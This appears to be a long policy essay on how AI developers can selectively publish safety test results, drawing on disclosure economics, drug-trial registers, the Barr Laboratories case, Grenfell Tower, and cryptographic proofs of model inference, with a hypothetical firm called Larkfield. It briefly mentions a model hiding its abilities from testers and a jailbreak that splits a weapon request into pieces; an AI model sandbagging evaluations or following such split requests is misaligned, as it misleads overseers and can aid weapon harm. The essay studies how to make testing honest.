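In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) find that customers make better decisions as the seller's stakes rise. In their model, the seller designs each test as it goes along and publishes as many results as it likes. It persuades customers less often than it would if all testing were public, but gives them better evidence. This is probably because a wary customer who knows how much the seller wants the sale will accept only very strong evidence. This works only if the seller can supply evidence that strong, and a safety test that an unsafe model sometimes passes by luck may not be strong enough.

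A clever owner can select which results to publish without making the record look too good, so even a suspicious reader may not notice the selection. In Gao's *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), a sender's best strategy is roughly to decide how good it wants to appear and then publish a large body of evidence with the mix of results a sender that good would normally have. If readers expect a safe model to pass 95% of its tests, an owner with a large private record can publish nineteen passes and one failure. A few reported failures in a system card are therefore weak evidence that the card is complete.

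### How suspicious people are in experiments

All of these models depend on people drawing the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game. One player, the sender, privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show a second player the true number or show nothing. The second player then guessed the number and earned more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. As in the five-grade example, the second player should have taken silence to mean a 1.

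Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other player to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many players who were shown no number were not sceptical enough, and senders took advantage of that. Jin and colleagues observed this excess trust when players did not get repeated feedback about the withheld numbers. Readers of safety reports seldom get such feedback, because failures left out of a report usually stay hidden.

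A newer experiment studies selection separately from silence. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), 414 students played a game with a red or a yellow urn, each equally likely. The urns held lettered balls, and 45% of those in the red urn were As, against 10% in the yellow one. A sender knew the urn's colour, saw a number of balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one or three of them. The receiver then estimated the chance that the urn was red, and the sender earned more for a higher estimate whatever the true colour.

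When the sender had one ball and could show one, it showed the ball 66% of the time. Receivers who saw nothing overestimated the chance of red by about 10 percentage points on average. When the sender had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, it almost always filled every space with its best ones.

Receivers only partly understood this. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of red at 82% on average if it was the only ball drawn, and at 64% if the sender had picked it from 50. A sender who always shows the best of 50 balls can produce an A from the yellow urn 99.5% of the time, so the right estimate after seeing an A from such a sender would be almost exactly 50%. Some senders were more honest, which made an A a little more informative, but receivers were still about 10 points too optimistic across all messages in this version of the game.

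Unlike someone reading a system card, the receivers knew how many balls the sender had drawn, and after every round they saw what it had left out. Real customers lack these advantages, but they might compensate by being more expert than students or having more money at stake. Still, the receivers' mistake was about as large for selected evidence as for silence, and selected evidence was much more common. Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring senders to fill every available space would do little when senders have plenty of balls to choose from, because they already fill the spaces.

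A minority of senders seemed unwilling to mislead. In the game with 50 balls and three spaces, 17% of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held back when it was yellow. They earned about 51 points a round, while senders who always showed their best earned about 65. Some people will evidently give up money to avoid deceiving a stranger. A company may find this harder to keep up if its rivals are willing to mislead.

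### Reputation, customers and rivals

The case for voluntary disclosure can survive most of these objections, because real owners face pressures that the simple models leave out. They sell to the same customers for years, and if a leak or a lawsuit exposes a hidden failure, those customers will doubt the next system card too. An owner that expects to be around for a long time therefore has a reason to be candid. Large customers can also ask direct questions. Once a ministry asks Larkfield how its model handled a weapon request split into small pieces, Larkfield can't stay silent without refusing to answer a specific question. And once rivals publish scores on a standard test, everyone knows that the test exists and that a serious company can afford to run it.

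In Dye's model, these pressures raise p for these tests. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, owners hide only results below 0.09, instead of all those below 0.41. The pressures might also explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have published some unflattering results.

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies, and a year later Apple, to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. There was no penalty for breaking them, but the commitments were public and the companies well known, which makes this a fair test of whether concern for reputation is enough to make companies keep such promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024.

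The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. Low scores do not always mean broken promises, because most of the commitments required companies to act but not to publish proof that they had.

The commitment on public reporting is different because the companies had publicly promised the White House that they would publish. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) met the criterion for reporting safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues observe that market forces clearly encourage companies to report capabilities. Those forces apparently did much less to encourage reporting of safety results, even with the promise in place.

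These figures have limitations. The commitments were vague, and the two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the 480 individual scores. Some of the companies, such as Adobe and Palantir, do not mainly develop large general-purpose models, and the promises covered only new models more powerful than earlier ones. The search may also have missed some documents. But the criterion for safety evaluations was fairly easy to meet, because it did not require a company to publish every result. Larkfield could probably have met it with its three passes.

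The scores do fit partial unraveling. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Peer pressure may have raised their scores. Or perhaps companies with large safety teams were more likely to join and would have published as much anyway.

If unraveling were working fully, the silent companies would now be losing customers or starting to publish. More recent evidence shows little sign of either. The Transparency Index found the same gap later in 2025, and the 2026 review of Chinese developers found that published safety results were rare. On Hugging Face, a model's popularity has no link to its documentation, but one would expect a link if users took silence to mean bad results. Companies signed a new White House accord in September 2026, but it too is voluntary.

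A customer with enough bargaining power could go further and demand a written statement from Larkfield that the customer has seen the result of every safety test Larkfield ran on the model. Larkfield would have to disclose the seven failures, refuse, or lie, and a lie is easier to punish than an omission. Most customers are too small to insist on this. Even a ministry would have to agree with Larkfield on what counts as a test and then rely on Larkfield's count, because nobody else records the tests Larkfield starts.

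## Registering tests in advance and reporting every result

A register of tests would give Larkfield's customers the number of tests run, which they now lack. Before running a test, the owner would record the test, its method and its pass mark in a register that someone else keeps, a practice called pre-registration. The owner would then report the result, good or bad, and anyone could compare the register with the owner's system card.

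Each step prevents a different kind of selection. If Larkfield registers ten tests and publishes three results, readers can see that seven are missing, and the duty to report requires Larkfield to publish those too, even if they are failures. Fixing the pass mark in advance stops it from choosing one that its model happened to clear, and fixing the number of runs stops it from trying new seeds until the model passes. Readers can also compare the register with the reported results to catch an owner that switches measures, for example by registering a test of whether the model will help make a weapon and then reporting how often it adds a warning.

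A register would also make public suspicion more effective. In Dye's model, an owner can hide a poor result because customers don't know whether it has any result at all. Once a registered test is overdue, customers know the owner probably has a result, and they can reasonably treat its silence as bad news.

### Drug trials

Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to win approval for a drug. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* explains that the FDA therefore knows about trials that never reach a medical journal. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues used the FDA's records to find out what had happened to 74 antidepressant trials, which covered 12 drugs and 12,564 patients (*Effectiveness of antidepressants*). *Reporting bias in medical research* reports their findings.

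| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. The published trials also overstated the size of the drugs' effect by 32% overall. Companies may not be to blame for every missing trial, since journals also prefer positive results.

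The 11 trials whose results became positive when published in a journal show why a register needs to record more than a trial's existence. Researchers normally name one measure in advance, the primary outcome, by which they will judge the treatment. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* covers a larger set of 105 trials and identifies ten whose published versions left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the primary outcome with another, which nobody could have detected from the journal articles alone.

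A register does little to change what readers believe if they can't easily consult it. The companies had registered all 74 trials with the FDA, but this did not prevent the selection, because few doctors would have looked in the FDA's files. Even researchers sometimes had to request trial data under the Freedom of Information Act.

ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US register of trials, opened in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

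Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, between 48% and 56% of the trials could have reported success, close to the earlier 57%.

This is suggestive, but much else may have changed between the two periods. Kaplan and Irvin checked some alternative explanations. For example, the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, and industry sponsorship was very common among the later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. But their list shows that 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, so the researchers probably registered those trials after the work had begun. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes when they wrote up the results.

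Since 2007, US law has also required the sponsors of most trials to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's main completion date. Persistent failure can lead to fines of more than $10,000 a day. In 2026 the FDA found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by this requirement had no results on the site, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA cracks down on sponsor and researchers' failure to publish trial data*. In March the agency sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to over 2,200 sponsors and researchers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026).

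The FDA has hardly used its stronger powers. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, as of April 2026. The agency's own list, *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, shows no fines against the eight parties on it. The FDA rejected a petition to impose fines but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

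About 70% of these trials have results on record, which is a considerable achievement for a public register when sponsors that don't report have little reason to fear a fine. But the missing 30% could include most of the failures. An AI company whose model failed three out of ten tests could withhold all three results and still match the drug industry's rate of compliance.

### Testing into compliance

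Manufacturers also test their products, and a manufacturer whose sample fails can test another. The trade journal BioPharm International describes the worst abuse as testing a batch repeatedly until a sample passes, then accepting the whole batch on that one result. The industry calls this "testing into compliance".

The leading case is *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, which the US District Court for the District of New Jersey decided in 1993. FDA inspectors had criticised Barr, a drug manufacturer, for how it handled failed tests, including leaving failing results out of the studies meant to show that its manufacturing processes were reliable. The government argued that a batch should fail if a single result fell outside the permitted range, unless the company could show that the result was invalid. Barr argued that a batch had not failed until further tests confirmed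 the first result.

Judge Alfred Wolin took a position between the two. He considered the government's rule extreme, since it could condemn a batch over one bad tablet in a million. But he held that a company can't just retest after a failing result. It must investigate the failure and keep a written record. It must also decide in advance when testing will end, and reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory then.

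The court warned against averaging for a similar reason. Results of 89, 89 and 92 average 90, which is just inside a permitted range of 90 to 110, although two of the three are outside it. A few later passes can't cancel a failure either. The court thought five passes out of six would not be enough, but seven out of eight might be.

The same standard would make a great difference in AI testing. Suppose an unsafe model passes a test 20% of the time. In eight independent runs, it has an 83% chance of passing at least once, but less than one chance in 10,000 of passing seven or more times. A safe model that passes 95% of the time has a 94% chance of passing at least seven. Eight runs are therefore nearly worthless as evidence of safety if the owner can publish a single pass and omit the rest, but passing at least seven is very strong evidence if the owner must report all eight.

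The standard in Barr can also be applied to broken tests. Larkfield could set a failing result aside, but only after recording it, looking for the cause and supporting its explanation with evidence. Wolin accepted that a laboratory can't always find the cause of an error, but it then has to do more retesting than it would after an obvious mistake.

According to Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Out-of-Spec Test Results for All Reintroduced Products Must Be Reported*, a later consent order required Barr to tell the FDA about every failing result on the suspended drugs it reintroduced. The FDA now has industry-wide guidance on evaluating such results. It covers any result outside the limits set in a drug application, in an official standard or by the manufacturer itself, so a company can't avoid it by calling its own limit informal. BioPharm International calls the court's conclusions peculiar and blames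 them, together with the FDA's response, for turning a minor quality-control problem into a major one.

These rules still depend on records that the manufacturer keeps and the FDA inspects later. The FDA's December 2021 rule on food testing, *Laboratory Accreditation for Analyses of Foods*, avoids this in certain cases, such as when an importer wants the agency to release food detained at the border. The importer must use an accredited laboratory, which must send the results straight to the FDA. The importer therefore can't collect three failing reports and submit only a fourth that passes. But it still chooses and pays the laboratory, and it may be able to screen its goods privately before the official test.

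### Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. It spread rapidly because a recent refurbishment had covered the outside of the building with combustible panels and insulation. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, found that "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold these materials was a very significant reason they were chosen. All the companies had test results to show, and some of the results were genuine.

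Arconic made the panels, thin sheets of aluminium around a plastic core. Builders could rivet them flat to a frame or fold them into shallow boxes called cassettes and hang them on rails. In December 2004 a French laboratory, CSTB, tested both forms for Arconic. The riveted panels appeared to earn a B on the European fire scale, which runs from A1 down to F. CSTB had to stop the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panels were giving off too much heat.

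The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes what Arconic then did with the two results. In 2007 Arconic sought a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial body whose approval British builders relied on. The contract required Arconic to disclose any test data it had. When the BBA asked for fire data on the standard panel, an Arconic manager sent only the riveted result and implied there was no other. The BBA's certificate, issued in January 2008, did not distinguish between riveted panels and cassettes, the form used on Grenfell Tower.

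Arconic denies concealing information from any certifier or customer. In a statement quoted in Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report*, it says that its test reports were publicly available. But an Arconic witness accepted at the Inquiry that the cassette result would probably have stayed secret if the fire had not happened.

Arconic already had a contractual duty to disclose, but the duty failed because the BBA didn't know there was a second test to ask about. The laboratory, CSTB, did know. If it had entered both tests in a register or sent both results to the BBA, the BBA would have had to ask about the one Arconic hadn't disclosed. A register might not have exposed that even the pass was doubtful. In 2016 the same manager wrote in an internal email that Arconic had got its B for the riveted panels by "arranging" the system to pass.

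The insulation makers misdescribed what they had tested. Celotex passed a test of a complete wall in May 2014 with fire-resistant boards in critical positions. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), the laboratory that ran the test, left these boards out of its report, and the Inquiry found the laboratory complicit. Kingspan relied on a 2005 test to sell insulation for tall buildings, although it changed the product in 2006 and walls containing the new version performed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008. Little of Kingspan's product was on Grenfell Tower, but the Inquiry concluded that Kingspan's marketing of it had encouraged unethical practices in the trade.

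A register could have caught Kingspan if each entry identified the exact version of the product. AI companies would need the same precaution, because a model can change after its safety test while keeping its name. The Celotex test would also have required an inspector to compare the actual wall with the registered design.

The certifiers made all this easier. The BBA accepted false wording that Kingspan proposed, and it renewed Arconic's certificate after Arconic ignored repeated requests for new information. The body that accredited the certifiers relied too heavily on their candour.

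The Inquiry recommended that manufacturers give a new construction regulator the full testing history of any product it certifies. The government accepted this in principle. MHCLG's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026), from Britain's housing ministry, sets out what it plans to require:

- A manufacturer that hires a testing house or certifier must tell it about relevant past tests, including failed ones, and must share later results too.
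- The regulator will be able to demand any test information it needs, and can ask licensed testing bodies for their overall rates of passes and failures.
- Manufacturers must take all reasonable steps to meet legitimate requests for test information, if necessary under a confidentiality agreement.

The ministry had also considered a rule closer to pre-registration. Manufacturers would have declared before each test whether it was for research or to support a product on the market, and would have had to disclose the second kind. The ministry decided that the duties above would achieve the same aim better, but they might not have been enough in Arconic's case. The duty to mention past tests would carry legal penalties, but it resembles the one in Arconic's contract with the BBA. Testing bodies recognised by the European Union, which might include a French laboratory, will also not need a British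 licence.

Most of this still needs legislation. MHCLG's *Consultation on the General Safety Requirement for Construction Products* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for bringing one part into force, a general safety duty for products that no mandatory standard covers.

### When a duty to disclose reduces testing

The main objection to compulsory disclosure is that an owner can avoid bad results by not testing. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite argued in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a seller that must publish every result may prefer not to test, even if it would have tested and published without that duty.

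Take Dye's model again, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, but let the owner decide whether to run the test, at a cost of 0.01. Without a duty to disclose, an owner that tests publishes only results above t, the price of a model with no published result. On average it receives

t × t + (1 − t) × (1 + t)/2 = (1 + t²)/2

An owner that never tests receives t, so the gain from testing is (1 + t²)/2 − t, which equals (1 − t)²/2. If t is 0.41, the gain is about 0.17, far more than the test costs. So more owners test, which makes silence look worse and increases the gain further.

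If the law requires owners to publish every result and everyone obeys, customers no longer suspect a silent owner of hiding anything, so they pay 0.5, the average quality, for an untested model. An owner that tests receives a price equal to its model's true quality, which is also 0.5 on average, but spends 0.01 on the test. Owners therefore do better by not testing, and customers get no results, although the law was meant to give them more.

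Steven Shavell studied a similar problem in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), where sellers face different costs of learning about their goods and buyers can't see those costs. Sellers who may keep quiet about bad news have an extra reason to investigate, and a duty to disclose removes it. Shavell doesn't treat this as a decisive objection to the duty, because some of the investigation it discourages may not have been worth its cost.

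The argument probably overstates the danger for AI, because owners need tests to find faults they can fix as well as to impress customers, and they may fear being sued over a danger they never checked for. They are most likely to skip tests that could reveal embarrassing faults that are hard to fix. If Larkfield suspected that its model could hide its abilities from testers, and did not know how to prevent this, a duty to publish would give it a good reason not to test for it.

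One reply is to require the tests as well as the disclosure. Drug companies can't avoid bad results by skipping trials, since the FDA won't approve a drug without trials. If Larkfield had to run ten named tests before release and publish all the results, it could no longer choose not to know how its model performs on them.

Someone then has to choose the ten tests, and the list will go out of date as models gain new abilities. Owners will train their models to pass it. A small developer may be unable to afford the tests, while a large one can easily afford them. The original problem also remains for any test not on the list, because an owner that would have to publish the result can avoid doing so by not running the test. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting owners report exploratory tests to it in confidence and giving them time to fix what they find. The public would see less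 in the meantime, but owners would have less reason to avoid testing.

### What an AI test register would contain

An entry in such a register would have to fix the choices an owner could otherwise make after seeing the score. The entry for one of Larkfield's tests might look like this.

| Part of the entry | What Larkfield records before the test | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A fingerprint of the release version and its safeguards | Testing one version and selling another |
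| Claim | The model refuses a weapon request even when it arrives in small pieces | Answering an easier question |
| Set-up | 200 conversations, with a search engine available | Choosing helpful prompts or tools |
| Runs | Three, with fixed seeds, after which testing stops | Retrying until the model passes |
| Pass mark | No more than one harmful answer in the 600 conversations | Moving the mark |
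| Grounds for discarding the result | A scoring error that a second examiner confirms | Finding fault only with failed tests |
| Due date | 30 days after registration | Leaving a failure "in progress" for ever |

Larkfield would later add the result, any departure from the plan, and its reasons if it discarded the test. The prompts could stay in a sealed file with the regulator, so that attackers don't see them and future models aren't trained on them. The register should also group entries by model. Otherwise Larkfield could register 50 versions of a test and point customers to the one its model passed.

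Several recent proposals cover parts of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. At a minimum, the owner must state what results would have changed its conclusion. For instance, if it says that poor scores on easy tests show that a model is not dangerous, it must also say which scores would have shown that the model was dangerous. Full credit requires the owner to state whether it registered these interpretations in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Read literally, this requirement could be met by an owner that states it did not register them.

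The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* starts earlier, with the design of the test. It covers whether developers published a verifiable plan before they built the evaluation. The plan would set out what the evaluation would measure and how they would select or exclude tasks. Publishing it would make it harder to drop tasks that a favoured model fails. But both proposals are formats for describing reported tests, so readers would still not learn about a test that the owner left out.

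A recent experiment shows that registering AI tests is practical, even for models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses the problem that researchers who use language models as a tool can try different models and settings until they get the result they want. Its authors tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered a final method on 25 March 2026, with rules for which future models would count. Six models released later met the rules. The first, Grok 4.20, was the main test, and the other five were used to check whether the result lasted.

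An AI company could do the same with safety by registering the tests for its next model before training it. The company could not then choose tests to suit the model's strengths. But it would have more time to train the model for those tests, so someone else would have to supply the questions.

### Thousands of informal runs

A drug trial has a fairly clear start, but an AI company may run thousands of tests a day. Engineers ask a model a few questions to check that a change hasn't broken anything, and automated systems score each new snapshot during training. If every run needed its own entry and pass mark, the register would slow down ordinary work and make the important tests hard to find.

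The simplest solution is to register only the tests that the owner plans to cite, much as Britain considered for construction products. The owner could still run tests privately first, and whether that would defeat the rule depends on why the model passed. Suppose Larkfield's model has a 5% chance of passing a test, and Larkfield gets five lucky passes in 100 private runs. A newly registered run would still have only a 5% chance of passing, so the private runs haven't helped. But Larkfield may also learn from private runs that its model reliably refuses direct weapon requests and reliably fails when the request comes in pieces. It can then register the first test and never mention the second.

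Registering a fresh run therefore prevents the owner from picking a lucky result, but the owner can still choose an easy test. A required list of tests would limit that choice for known dangers. For other dangers, the rule could require registration based on what a run does, regardless of what the owner calls it. For example, owners might have to register any run that uses at least half of a safety test on a version of the model from the last month before release. This would include a full rehearsal but not an engineer's quick check.

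Larkfield could report the remaining runs as totals. The testing software can log each run automatically, and a cryptographic log would make it hard to alter an entry later. If Larkfield disclosed that 12 of the 340 snapshots it ran the split-request test on had passed, readers could see, without reading 340 reports, that any one of those passes was weak evidence.

An auditor would still have to check that the log was complete. Missing runs don't appear in the log, so the auditor needs a separate source, such as the company's records of computer use. Suppose these records show every run, but 5% of the runs are missing from the log. If the auditor picks 60 runs at random from the records and looks for each in the log, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. This check doesn't take much work, but it fails if the company can run tests on machines whose records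 the auditor never sees.

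## What cryptographic proofs can and cannot show about missing tests

Even if a log has no missing runs, an owner that keeps its model's weights secret could enter a made-up score. Cryptographic proofs can rule this out, because an owner can attach one to a test result and anyone can then check that the model produced that result. Whether such proofs can also expose a test that the owner left out depends on exactly what they prove.

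### Proving a single test

In 2024, South and colleagues described a scheme that works for many kinds of model. Larkfield could use it for the test in which someone splits a weapon request into small pieces.

1. Commit to the weights. Larkfield puts the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and publishes the string as the model's fingerprint. Changing one weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find other weights with the same one.
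2. Fix the test set. Larkfield settles which conversations the test will contain.
3. Run the model. This happens in the ordinary way, and Larkfield keeps every input and output.
4. Prove the score. For each output, Larkfield computes a zero-knowledge proof that weights with the published fingerprint produce that output from that input. It can publish all these proofs, or add one that covers only the total score and keeps the individual answers private.
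5. Check the model in use. A customer who later gets an answer from Larkfield's service can challenge the company to prove that it came from weights with the same fingerprint.

Customers can challenge a random sample of answers instead of every one. If Larkfield secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching it. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a system of spot checks for model substitution and overcharging that slows the service by less than 1%.

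Step 4 is harder for a safety test than for a multiple-choice exam because someone has to judge whether an answer in a long conversation is harmful. If a second AI model does the judging, its work needs a proof too. The fingerprint in this scheme covers only the weights, so it would not reveal that Larkfield had removed a separate filter after the test.

The checker doesn't have to repeat the model's billions of multiplications. Many of these systems use a method called sumcheck, which reduces checking a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

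A small sum shows how it works. Take f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y. If x and y can each be 0 or 1, the four possible values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their sum is 10. To prove this, the prover adds up over y and sends the line s(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 3 + 4x. The checker confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 10, picks a random x, say 5, and computes s(5) = 23. The prover must now show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 23, a sum with half as many terms. After one more round, with a random y of 7, the checker needs only the value f(5, 7) = 18. In a real proof, the prover must take such values from the data it committed to, which ties the proof to the fingerprint.

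A prover who claims that the sum is 11 has to send a false line in the first round. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line gives a wrong value for almost any x the checker picks. The prover then has to defend another false sum, and the checker catches the false claim at the last value. Real systems draw x from an enormous range, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance that a false claim gets through any one round at about 1 in 10^31. In a published proof, each random x comes from a hash of everything the prover has sent so far, so the checker doesn't have to take part.

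### Costs in 2024 and 2026

South and colleagues could produce proofs only for very small language models. For a model with 250,000 weights, one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte key. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token needed its own proof, so a ten-token answer would have taken almost eight hours on one machine.

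Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which the company built with academic and industry partners. The other system is Solberg's Sable, from the company MoonMath.ai.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | 0.0004 | Yes |
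| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 2.6 | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 110 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 44 | No |

These figures come from different machines and cover different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of progress. FlashProve also benefits from its model's design, which uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, which would take about nine seconds at FlashProve's rate.

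Proving still takes much more computing than running the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives an overhead of 72 to 94 times per graphics processor (GPU), compared with a widely used program for running models. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable. But an owner needs to prove only its official tests, and Sable proves a 4,096-token conversation in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. If Larkfield's test had 600 such conversations, and its model were the size of Solberg's, the proofs would take 15 hours on one GPU and cost about $38, so cost is no longer a good reason to refuse to prove a test of this kind.

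The remaining technical limits are more of a problem. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, fewer than a long conversation contains. Sable has handled 16,384, but it does not hide the weights completely. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

Both systems also prove an integer version of the model, because ordinary AI arithmetic rounds numbers in ways that vary between machine set-ups. Solberg finds that Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the ordinary model 86.3% of the time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, for FlashProve, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's first choice at every token. An owner that proves a safety score for the integer version but sells the ordinary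 one has therefore proved something about a slightly different model. The difference may be harmless, but someone would have to test that too.

### Secure hardware

Attestation takes much less computing to show that a run took place. The owner runs the test inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's operator can't read it. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the software both sides agreed on. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) puts the extra computing at less than 5%.

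In return, the outsider has to trust more people. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer and whoever operates the computer could defeat the protection by working together. The outsider must also trust the manufacturer to keep its keys safe, and must take its word for the lowest layers of the chip's software, which are closed. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection it promises for its H100 chip. That exclusion matters if the computer is in the model owner's building, where the owner has unlimited time to tamper with it.

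Relying on a mathematical proof means trusting code, though not a chip. The FlashProve team wrote its security arguments in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that its paper, Lean protocol and working programs all match. The risk of a mismatch seems smaller than the risk of trusting the operator, since outsiders can inspect the published code.

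### Proving a run and proving completeness

South and colleagues observe that a proof of a test score shows that some model produces that score on that test. Larkfield's customers need to know that the model didn't fail any other test. A proof about one run can establish the score, but it can't rule out failures in other runs that Larkfield might have made, on any computer.

So Larkfield could prove all ten runs and publish only three proofs. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the other seven runs, because running a model does not change its weights.

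Even when proofs are required, selecting the best result takes little extra computation. South and colleagues recommend running the model first and computing the proof later, so that customers don't have to wait for their answers. An owner can likewise run a test 36 times without proofs, look at the scores, and prove only the best one. At Sable's overhead, that single proof would take more computation than the 36 runs put together.

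A proof therefore doesn't raise the value of a selected pass, because the earlier calculation of that value already assumed the pass was genuine. A proof might even do harm if customers mistake its mathematical certainty for certainty that the model is safe.

Proofs are more useful against an owner that claims to have published everything, because one counterexample refutes the claim. Suppose Larkfield attaches a proof to every answer its service gives. A customer who gets a harmful answer by splitting a weapon request into pieces can then prove that the answer came from Larkfield's service. An employee with the attested record of an unpublished failure could likewise prove that the record is genuine.

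### High scores that hold only on the audit data

An owner that knows the questions in advance can also mislead customers with a single proven test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines cryptographic schemes that certify a model's accuracy or fairness without revealing its weights or training data. It shows that a dishonest owner could get a certificate of over 99% accuracy on the audit data for a model that was less than 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind.

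The cryptography worked as its designers intended, but most existing security definitions required only that the certified result be true of one fixed set of audit data. The model didn't have to do as well on other data from the same source, so an owner could prepare it for the audit and still meet the definition. Luck and colleagues propose stricter definitions that cover this case, and prove that their general template for audit protocols satisfies them.

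The experiment measured accuracy, and safety tests may be easier or harder to cheat in this way. But the weakness is in the statement the schemes are designed to prove, so a proof of the same statement that ran faster or used less computation would have it too.

### Drawing the questions after the commitment

The obvious defence is for the owner to commit to the weights before someone else draws the questions. The owner then can't train the submitted model on those questions, or test several snapshots on them and submit the best. A model that gets 30% of questions right has less than one chance in 20 billion of answering all 20 fresh ones correctly.

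Xia and colleagues describe *zkLLMPoT* (2026) as a system that certifies that a committed model reaches a claimed result on inputs an auditor chooses. Proving the operations it covers takes about 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and an input of 512 tokens.

An owner can get around the rule by committing to 20 snapshots, requesting questions for each, and citing only the one that passes. The rule therefore has to allow only one commitment per release or make the owner report the result for every commitment. The rule also creates a problem for the test's supplier, since an owner that has seen the questions can train its next model on them.

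Public randomness can prevent the person who draws the questions from favouring the owner. The owner and the test's supplier agree on a large pool of questions, and the supplier keeps the pool sealed but publishes its fingerprint. A number that neither side controls, such as the result of a national lottery, then determines which questions the model gets. Anyone can repeat the selection once the supplier opens the pool. The same number can fix the random seed the model uses to pick its words. Sable already proves that the model used a seed derived from a number the customer supplies. But when an owner tests its own model, the owner is the customer and could keep trying new numbers, so the number has to come from elsewhere.

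An owner that may use the lottery result from any day it likes gets a new try every day, so it has to name the lottery day at the time it commits to the weights. If it then publishes nothing, everyone knows a result is overdue.

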